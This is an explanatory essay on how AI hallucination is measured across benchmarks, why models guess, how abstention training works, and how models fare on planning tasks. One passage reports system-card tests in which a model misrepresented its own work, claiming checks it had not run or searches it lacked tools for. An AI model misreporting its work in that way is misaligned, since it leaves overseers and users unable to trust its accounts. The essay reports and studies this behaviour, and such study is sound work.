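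Removing easy questions affects the three measures differently. For example, a model that gets 3,600 of 6,000 questions right and 1,200 wrong, and abstains on the other 1,200, has an accuracy of 60%, a net score of 40 and a hallucination rate of 50%. Removing 2,000 questions that it always gets right lowers its accuracy to 40% and its net score to 10, even though the model hasn't changed. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate counts only wrong answers and abstentions. The actual change also included new and corrected questions, which could move the hallucination rate in either direction.

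Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, which predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, has two very different models near the top. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. The other figures in this table are calculated from the published scores and rounded.

| Per 100 questions, version 1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
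|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | At most 49 | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 2 or 3 | 5 | 22 |
| Hallucination rate | 4% | 11% | About 70% |
| Net score | At most 46 | 54 | 46 |

Argon's accuracy was at most about 49%. Its hallucination rate was so low that a higher accuracy would have put its net score above that of Fable 5.1, which ranked third with 46, and Argon wasn't in the top three.

Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave at least 19 more correct answers than Argon and about 20 more false ones. If a false answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, Fable 5.1 is at least as good a choice. If a false answer does twice as much harm, Fable 5.1 scores 24 (68 correct answers minus twice its 22 false ones), and Argon scores higher as long as its accuracy is above about 30%. Fable 5.1's extra knowledge is probably worth having for a lawyer who looks up every citation anyway, but a patient who will act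 on the answer would be better off using Argon or asking a doctor.

Carbon is another example of why the hallucination rate shouldn't be read alone. Its rate is nearly three times Argon's, but it gives at least 9 more correct answers per 100 questions and only 2 or 3 more false ones, and it has the best net score of any model on that leaderboard. Once Google redirects Argon requests to Carbon, users who chose Argon for its caution will get Carbon's behaviour instead.

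Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of about 49% was on version 1 of the benchmark, so it isn't directly comparable with Argon's 4%. But removing saturated questions can't explain a gap that large, and the new questions could explain it only if they were oddly easy to abstain on. Google almost certainly made its models much more willing to say that they don't know, at least when told in the prompt that abstaining is better than being wrong, which few people mention in their own questions.

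## False statements in summaries, searches and everyday conversations

On AA-Omniscience, a model must answer from memory, but people often give a chatbot a document or let it search the web. Both should reduce false statements, because the model can read the answer instead of recalling it, but they also change what counts as an error.

Suppose a company report gives last year's revenue as $40 million, but the true figure was $44 million. A summary that repeats $40 million is faithful to the report but false. If the model changes the figure to $44 million without saying so, the summary is true but misrepresents the report. With a search tool, the model might find the right page and misread it, or accurately repeat a page that is wrong. Everyday conversations include all of these cases, along with questions the model answers from memory, so a model can improve on one kind of test while getting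 worse on another.

### Summaries of a supplied document

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, tests how faithfully models summarise articles. It asks a model to summarise an article using only the information in it, without making inferences. Vectara's own detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5. The rate excludes articles that a model declined to summarise, so Vectara also publishes how often each model answered.

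Unlike the AA-Omniscience rate, this one includes the good results in its total, so the two can't be compared.

By late 2025 the top models' scores on Vectara's original 1,000 articles were close together. The company replaced those articles with more than 7,700 others, some as long as 32,000 tokens, in fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex, such as a page from a chip manual explaining which pins determine how a device starts up. Vectara also changed the prompt slightly.

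GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had a hallucination rate of about 1.4% on the old articles, according to The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals*. On the new ones, Vectara measured a rate above 10% for GPT-5. Vectara had made the test harder, so the at least sevenfold increase doesn't mean that OpenAI had made the model worse.

Longer articles can raise the share of summaries that contain an error, even if the error rate per claim stays the same, because their summaries may make more claims. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with 5 claims has about a 5% chance of containing an error, and one with 40 claims has about a 33% chance. Vectara found higher rates for longer articles and for complex ones.

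Newer and larger models did not always do better. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models, had the lowest rate on the new leaderboard, at 3.3%, while the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. Yet Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in the SimpleQA Verified results that Google published when the model launched. Several other reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were also above 10% on Vectara's test. Perhaps reasoning models add inferences more often, which the prompt forbids. Some of those inferences may be true, but a test of faithfulness would still count them as errors.

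### Answers with browsing switched on

OpenAI has tested accuracy on prompts closer to what people ask ChatGPT. These results come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model, and cover production traffic with browsing enabled. GPT-5 thinking is the reasoning version and GPT-5 main is the faster one. The last column is calculated from the others, on the assumption that the grader marked every claim correct or incorrect.

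| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

Even with reasoning and search, o3 was no more accurate than GPT-4o. GPT-5 thinking's rate of incorrect claims was about 65% lower than o3's. It made almost as many correct claims per response as o3, so little of the gain came from saying less. GPT-5 main was a smaller improvement over GPT-4o, and its answers contained about 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o's.

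The same model can look quite different in the first two columns. If GPT-5 thinking's incorrect claims were scattered at random, about 29% of its responses would contain at least one. OpenAI found a major error in only 4.8% of responses, so most of the errors were minor or clustered in a few responses. For someone asking about a drug dose, the rate of major errors matters more.

OpenAI compared the next two models in its GPT-5.2 system card, on thousands of prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine reported these figures:

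| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The two tables can't be compared directly. GPT-5's share of incorrect claims is about three-quarters lower in the second table than in the first, but its share of responses with a major error is about 50% higher. A more accurate model should improve on both measures, so it is more likely that OpenAI changed the prompts, the grader or the way it divided responses into claims. Comparing GPT-5's 4.5% of incorrect claims in the first table with GPT-5.2's 0.8% in the second would suggest an 82% reduction, while the second table alone shows 27%.

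GPT-5.1 was slightly worse than GPT-5 on this test, although it did better on AA-Omniscience. A model can get better at abstaining on obscure questions while making a few more mistakes in ordinary answers. GPT-5.2 did better than both on this test.

### Conversations that users had flagged

In 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts (The Verge, 2026). OpenAI also reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

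Three months later OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with new ChatGPT versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes three sets of prompts: typical prompts from fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, prompts from conversations that users had flagged, and difficult "high-stakes" questions about medicine, law and finance. A grading model with web access checks the responses for errors and calculates the percentage of claims that are wrong and the percentage of responses with at least one wrong claim.

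Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Luna's were more than 60% lower on the high-stakes prompts but only about 30% lower on the others. DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* reports that, on the high-stakes set, responses containing an error were 68% less common with Sol and 62% less common with Luna.

If OpenAI used the same high-stakes prompts and grader in May and August, the two reductions together would mean that Sol made about 80% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI doesn't say that it did, so the 80% figure is only a rough indication. The reductions also don't show how many errors remain, since a 60% cut could be a drop from 10 false claims per hundred to 4, or from 1 to 0.4.

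The flagged conversations also have the problem Bowman raised about tests built to trick older models. For example, two equally good models might each always fail 10 of the same 100 prompts, with no overlap between their failures. If researchers keep only the prompts that the first model failed, it will get all of them wrong and the second will get all of them right, despite being no better overall.

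How much this favors a new model depends on which models made the mistakes that users flagged. If the mistakes came mostly from models older than both of the ones being compared, neither has much of an advantage. If many came from the immediate predecessor, the new model has an advantage. OpenAI says only that the conversations came from users of its "prior models". It also warns that error rates on these prompts should be much higher than in normal use.

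OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results only for flagged conversations. It measures whether a response contains any factual error and whether it repeats the error the user reported. The second measure is especially vulnerable to the selection problem, since a model with quite different weaknesses would rarely repeat an old model's mistake. The first is the better guide to overall accuracy, though the choice of conversations still affects it.

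OpenAI found that Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat errors that had been reported. The gains were largest at very low reasoning settings, and most ChatGPT use is at the lowest settings, according to the August card. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models released later in September, also made substantially fewer errors than their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

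### What fell from 12.2% to 4.2%

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) gave a more precise figure for Astra, reporting that its "hallucination rate" had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. This may mean that Sol got about one fact in eight wrong and Astra one in 24, but the article didn't say what the rate measured.

The figures come from a row labelled "Internal hallucination benchmark" in OpenAI's launch announcement. The announcement doesn't define the benchmark, but lists it in the table of alignment results, next to tests of whether a model gets around restrictions. The accompanying text describes a "capability-hallucination" test, which measures misleading claims that a model makes about its own capabilities, and says that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it could do. The figures in the row differ by a similar factor,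 since 12.2 divided by 4.2 is 2.9.

So the benchmark probably measures false statements about the model itself, such as claiming access to a tool it doesn't have. OpenAI doesn't confirm this, and the match could be a coincidence. Still, the row's position in the table and the size of the improvement both fit this interpretation, and nothing in the announcement connects the figures to the flagged conversations. The figures are poor evidence about how often Astra gets a date or a drug dose wrong.

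The figures also changed on launch day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, an article for Fortune, compared archived copies of the announcement. The first, from 2:23 p.m. on 3 September, listed rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. By 5:20 p.m. the rates were 2% and 9.4%, which raised the improvement from about threefold to nearly fivefold. By the following evening, the original figures were back.

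OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the test run. It said it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said that late changes to scores were common around launches. He wanted developers to explain what had changed whenever they revised a result. In this case both models' rates fell by two to three points and then rose by the same amount, which looks more like a change in the test settings than random variation.

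Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the system card had "barely any details about the evaluation" behind the hallucination figures. "It doesn't even include the number of test items," they said. The card's section on hallucinations covers only a test on flagged conversations, which may be different from the test that produced those figures.

The number of items determines how much the result could be due to chance. With 100 items, the 95% intervals are roughly 2% to 10% for a rate of about 4% and 7% to 20% for a rate of about 12%, so they overlap. With 1,000 items, they would be about 3% to 6% and 10% to 14%, leaving little doubt that Astra was better on that test.

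The system card describes two other tests of false statements that a model makes about its own work. In one, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search but has no search tool, and it fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. In the other, which uses programming tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting checks it hadn't done. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such statements, so the rates in ChatGPT may well be lower.

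These improvements matter because users will probably trust an answer more if they believe the model searched the web. But even when a model's claim to have searched is true, its answer can misstate the results.

### Long conversations and voting information

Mistakes can also build up over a conversation when a model treats its own earlier error as fact. *HalluHard* (2026) tests for this with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with follow-up questions. The model must cite sources for its factual claims. A grading system then searches the web, opens the cited documents and checks whether they support what the model wrote.

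The best configuration tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Search helped models find sources, but they often cited material that didn't support their claims. The questions are deliberately hard, and Anthropic has since released five newer Opus models, so 30% is not an estimate for today's models in everyday use.

People also use chatbots for voting information, and an answer that was right at the last election can be wrong at the next. In November 2026, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* described a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, just before the US midterm elections, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

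Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface instead of the consumer product. This objection is reasonable in principle, because a chatbot's instructions and search tools can affect its answers as much as the model does. However, the nonprofit said it had got similar results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

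ChatGPT's rate of one in ten is far higher than the 0.8% of claims that GPT-5.2 got wrong in OpenAI's test, but the two measure different things. The voting test counts whole answers, including outdated ones, and covers only one subject, where rules differ by state and change between elections. An answer with nine correct details and the wrong registration deadline has a 10% error rate by claims, but it could still keep someone from voting.

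## Why models guess and how far false answers can fall

Some updates have made false answers rarer and others have made them more common, and web search hasn't eliminated them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that pretraining produces a model that makes up facts it hasn't learned, and that the usual way of scoring tests then gives developers little reason to train the model to say it doesn't know instead of guessing.

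### Writing true statements and recognising them

The argument starts by comparing two tasks, writing true statements and telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a list in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random plausible errors. A language model can sort this list, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If E is the number of possible errors, the rule is to label a statement valid when the model's probability for it is above 1/E, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

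err ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, m is the share of the list it sorts wrongly, and V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between how often statements above the cut-off appear in the model's output and in the training text.

The proof deals separately with the two ways of sorting wrongly:

1. If a false statement is above the cut-off, it makes up 1/(2E) of the list, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/E. Its share of the output is at least twice its share of the sorting mistakes.
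2. If true statements are below the cut-off, suppose they make up a share b of the training text, and so b/2 of the list. About the same share b of the model's own output must also be below the cut-off, give or take δ.
3. True statements can fill only V/E of that output, because there are at most V of them and each has a probability of 1/E or less. The rest must be false.

The bound is at its strongest for birthdays. Suppose a model has never seen a group of people's birthdays and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Every date is just below the cut-off, so the model rejects all the true birthdays and m is 50%. V/E is 1/364 and δ is 0, so at least 99.7% of the birthdays it writes must be false, and the actual share is 364 out of 365.

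The theorem assumes error-free training text and a finite set of plausible statements. Errors in the text would probably lead to more false statements. The more limiting assumption is that δ is small. A model that always writes "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but if that answer made up 10% of the training text, the model's δ would be 0.9 and the bound would guarantee nothing.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the cut-off, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training pushes the model to make that correction. Post-training has no such effect, and it made GPT-4's calibration worse. The bound therefore applies to a model that has only been pretrained and sets no minimum for a finished chatbot.

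### Facts that appear only once

A second theorem estimates how many falsehoods to expect when facts follow no pattern. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the others, and only one way of writing it. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, E is now the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and s is the "singleton rate". That is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N.

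The singleton rate matters because it helps estimate how many facts the model has never seen, and the errors are mostly about those facts. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the examples in a sample appear only once, about 20% of further examples will be ones the sample doesn't contain. A calibrated model imitates the training text, so it states birthdays for unfamiliar people about as often as the text would, and it has to invent the dates.

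If the singleton rate is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the lower bound on its error rate for birthdays is about 18% with 100 million training examples. With a million examples, the bound is only about 8%, because a much larger term for random variation is subtracted. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20% with 100 million examples, so the 18% bound is fairly tight.

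The theorem extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), whose setting had no questions or abstentions. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the 2023 result in controlled experiments. Deliberately miscalibrating a model, so that it put more probability on facts it had learned well, reduced hallucination, as the theory predicts.

Some errors have a different cause and are easier to fix. Asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts, probably because it processes text as tokens instead of letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and got the right answer, 1. Made-up book and article references may also be of this type, since most real publications appear in the training text several times. Better models can eliminate such mistakes, but they can't use reasoning to work out a birthday that is missing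 from the training text.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know, but the second half of the argument is that most tests reward guessing instead. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a better expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most.

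OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates the problem by comparing two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, the older test on which SimpleQA Verified is based. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Correct when it answered | 46% | 24% |
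| Correct minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini above GPT-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly three times as many false answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 51 more questions per hundred. If the two models know roughly the same facts, those extra abstentions prevented 49 false answers and lost 2 correct ones.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. A model whose answer has a probability c of being right can expect to score

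c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero only if c(1 − t) is greater than (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance is worth −0.2. The net score on AA-Omniscience has a penalty of 1, so it rewards any answer that is more likely right than wrong.

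Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. They want the main benchmarks to do this too, because a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh hundreds that reward guessing.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper published in Nature, tests a simple fix on four models and 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

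| Model | Correct, without the check | Correct, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check prevented about two to four false answers for every correct one it lost. It still lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

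Stating the rule didn't make the models cautious enough, though. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores make a useful fix look bad, but not how much those scores influence developers. Nobody has compared developers working under different scoring rules. The large drops on AA-Omniscience happened while most benchmarks still rewarded guessing, so scoring is probably one influence among several. Users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers in their questions, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model still has to estimate how much harm a mistake would do.

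### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, made a stronger claim, that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. Number all possible questions, and number all the models in a set that a computer program could list. Each stage of a model's training counts as a separate model.
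2. Define the "truth" so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is now wrong at least once.
3. To get infinitely many errors, make the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models up to that number. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every question after it.

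Another theorem covers any single model that a computer can run. Together, the results prove that no training procedure can produce a model that answers correctly in every world a computer program could define. They don't prove that a model must be wrong about drug doses or French history, because the correct answers in the proof are defined specifically to contradict the models.

Xu and colleagues also list some real problems that models can't always solve. One is to write out every string of n letters using a two-letter alphabet, which means more than a trillion strings for n = 40. Any model whose running time grows only polynomially with n will fail once n is large enough, but it could reply that the list is too long.

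The formal definition allows exactly one correct output for each question, so "I don't know" normally counts as a hallucination. In their discussion, however, Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in "some formal world". They also say their main theorem doesn't apply to models that can use outside knowledge, such as a database.

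Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never state a falsehood. Xu and colleagues' argument does imply that the calculator would be wrong in an invented world where 3 + 8 is 12, but that is no reason to distrust it in the real world.

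The two results are compatible. Xu and colleagues proved that a model can't always be right, but it can still avoid being wrong by declining to answer, as the calculator example shows. Neither result shows how often a general chatbot would have to decline. The calculator can identify exactly which questions it can handle, whereas a chatbot would have to do this on every subject. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the inevitability argument and also counts refusal as a failure, because it reveals that the model is incomplete. Refusals do make a model less useful, but they don't add to its false answers.

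Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, object to the claim on different grounds. They accept that every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs in some possible world, and even prove a stronger version, but they argue that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. For example, a model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but people almost never ask questions that long.

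They prove that the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. Because they make no assumptions about the structure of language or the truth, "enough" may mean far more data than anyone could collect. Their theorem is consistent with the singleton bound, since a model that had seen every likely question many times would rarely have to guess. The theorem doesn't help with facts that nobody has written down.

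More recent theory examines how often errors occur instead of whether they occur at all. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies algorithms that see examples from an unknown language and must produce new valid strings. It proves that algorithms allowed to make errors more often can handle more collections of languages, though some collections remain impossible at any error rate. This setting is very different from a chatbot answering questions, but the result suggests that forbidding all errors can limit what a system can do.

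### More knowledge

Developers can reduce false answers mainly by giving the model more knowledge, training it to judge better when to abstain, or letting it look things up.

A model that knows more has fewer gaps to fill with guesses, and its correct answers are useful in themselves. But adding knowledge reduces false answers gradually. If a model knew as much as GPT-6 Astra and answered every question on AA-Omniscience, it would probably still get more than a third of them wrong.

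The remaining gaps are also the hardest to fill because few documents mention the missing facts. Adding facts after pretraining can make a model hallucinate more. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) with new information first lowered hallucination rates and then raised them.

Extra knowledge can make it harder for a model to recognise its limits. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply say so, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough.

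### Better-judged abstention

A model can give fewer false answers without learning any new facts if it abstains on questions it would get wrong. Suppose it would get 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. If it abstains on 40 at random, it gives on average 36 correct answers and 24 false ones. If it abstains on exactly the 40 it would have got wrong, it gives 60 correct answers and no false ones. In both cases, the user gets no answer to 40 questions. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

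How close a model can get to the ideal depends on whether it is less confident when it is wrong. *CalibraRL* (2026) examined a model that answered using retrieved documents and found an average gap of about 32 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. Many of the wrong answers had confidence above 0.8. A threshold of 0.75 would let all of those through, and raising it to 0.9 would also block correct answers with confidence between 0.75 and 0.9.

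Training must also avoid making models abstain too often. In one experiment in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), a standard reinforcement learning method produced a small model that abstained on every training question. The paper's proposed method produced a model that solved 21% of the problems and abstained on 58%.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes showing the full response with low-confidence claims highlighted, rather than withholding the whole answer. This keeps more useful information, but users must check the highlighted claims themselves.

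### Whether abstention carries over to new subjects

Developers can't train a model on every subject people will ask about, so it matters whether a model that learns to abstain in one field will also abstain in others. The evidence is mixed.

*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on questions about time. After supervised training, both correctly abstained more often on other subjects, but the paper concluded that the ability was hard to transfer. *Abstain-R1* (2026), however, used reinforcement learning to make a 3-billion-parameter model abstain more often and more appropriately on general-knowledge questions, and interpreted this as a sign of transfer beyond the trained fields.

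*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* trained a model on maths problems and tested it on unanswerable questions in fields such as history, medicine and geography. It measured performance by F1, which here combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its abstentions that are justified. The model's F1 rose from 0.472 to 0.677 as the researchers increased a setting in the method. An ordinary model of similar size scored 0.590, so the trained model was worse at the low end of that setting and better at the high end. The paper calls this "hints of generalization", which seems about right.

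Even successful transfer may not be worth the effort. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) used one set of questions to train a small classifier on the internal states of a 7-billion-parameter model, then tested it on another set. The classifier scored 0.682, while giving the untrained model a third option, to abstain, scored 0.702. In a related test, the signal for when to abstain still ranked the new questions well. The losses came from the answers and from the rule that turned the signal into a decision. If that holds more widely, the signal may still pick out doubtful questions in a new field but need a different cut-off there.

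Later training can also weaken a model's habit of abstaining when it doesn't know the answer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning can do this, and *PhantomBench* (2026) cites a finding that training for reasoning makes models worse at abstaining. Both are consistent with OpenAI's o3 guessing much more often than its predecessor, o1.

Teaching a model to adjust its caution on request is harder still. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier method for making models follow a confidence threshold in the prompt did not make them behave differently at different thresholds. The paper presents a new method for making models follow the threshold.

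Most of these experiments used models far smaller than those in ChatGPT or Gemini. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience suggests a large developer can get a model to abstain across many subjects, though outsiders don't know how many of those subjects Google covered in training.

### Looking facts up

Search helps most with the rare facts that pretraining handles worst, since one accurate page is enough. It can also supply facts that postdate the model's training. Searching takes extra computation and time, and the answer can still be wrong if the page is wrong or the model misreads it. On HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was about twice as high without search, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

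Even with search, a model sometimes needs to abstain. If the search finds nothing, the model must either guess or say it doesn't know, and ordinary scoring still rewards a guess.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. It finds pages that answer another 30, but misreads 3 of them. No source answers the last 10, and the model abstains on 8 and guesses wrongly on 2. It gives 5 false answers, compared with about 40 if it had guessed at everything it didn't know. Better abstention would prevent the 3 false answers caused by misreading only if the model could tell that it had misread the page.

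## Reasoning failures retested on newer models

A word problem or a sliding puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, unlike a question about a birthday the model never learned. When models failed at these self-contained problems, critics often concluded that the models don't reason at all and only imitate solutions from their training text. Researchers have since repeated many of the experiments on newer models and found that some of the original tests were faulty.

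### Planning

In computer science, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. To move a package from Paris to London, for example, the plan is to load it onto a truck, drive and unload it. Programs called planners have done this for decades by searching through possible states. Researchers argued in a series of studies that language models could not plan, even on small tasks. The block-stacking tasks in PlanBench, a widely used test set, have at most 5 blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer.

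*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) set a much harder test of 360 newly generated tasks in eight fields from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. The models received a formal description of each task, two worked examples from other fields and a list of common mistakes, and they couldn't run code. A separate program checked every plan and accepted any valid one, however long.

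The researchers also made a disguised copy of each task by replacing every name with a random string. This makes no difference to a planner, which doesn't use the meanings of names like "truck" or "drive".

| Tasks solved out of 360 | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
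| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planner | 234 | 234 |

The old claim was right about GPT-3.5 and nearly right about GPT-4.1, but it is wrong about the newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best planner, which is close to a tie, but the results varied widely between fields. Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks about making and serving sandwiches, while no planner solved more than 31. It solved only 16 tasks about planetary rovers, while one planner solved 34. The models did best on tasks where a solution repeats the same pattern of actions.

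The planners also had only one processor core and 30 minutes per task, and they often finished in seconds, whereas the models need huge clusters of specialised chips. The test didn't require the shortest plan. Finding that is harder, and planners are still well ahead at it.

When the tasks were disguised, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the original problem, for example by identifying a grid with boxes to push as the game Sokoban. If it had been relying on memories of such games, the disguise should have lowered its score less in the four fields it recognised than in the four it never recognised. It solved 7 fewer tasks in each group (97 instead of 104 in the recognised fields and 134 instead of 141 in the others), so recognition doesn't seem to explain its success.

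Renaming the terms in a task can still make some models much worse at solving it. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the terms in block-stacking tasks without changing the tasks. The tested model's success rate fell from 67.5% with no terms renamed to 40% with all of them renamed. The model never refused to answer, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible at that point in the plan. The tasks were small enough for a basic search program to solve with limited computation.

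GPT-5 did much worse on the 8-puzzle, a simple toy in which the player slides eight numbered tiles into order on a 3-by-3 grid with one gap. No solvable arrangement needs more than 31 moves. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four models 50 random puzzles and no way to run code. With the most helpful prompt, GPT-5 solved 30% on the first attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved more than one puzzle.

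GPT-5 solved 68% of the puzzles when allowed up to three more attempts, each starting from its last valid position. With each attempt, it was given an explanation of its error and the length of the shortest solution. But its solutions took an average of 24 minutes and 49 moves, when 21 moves would have been enough.

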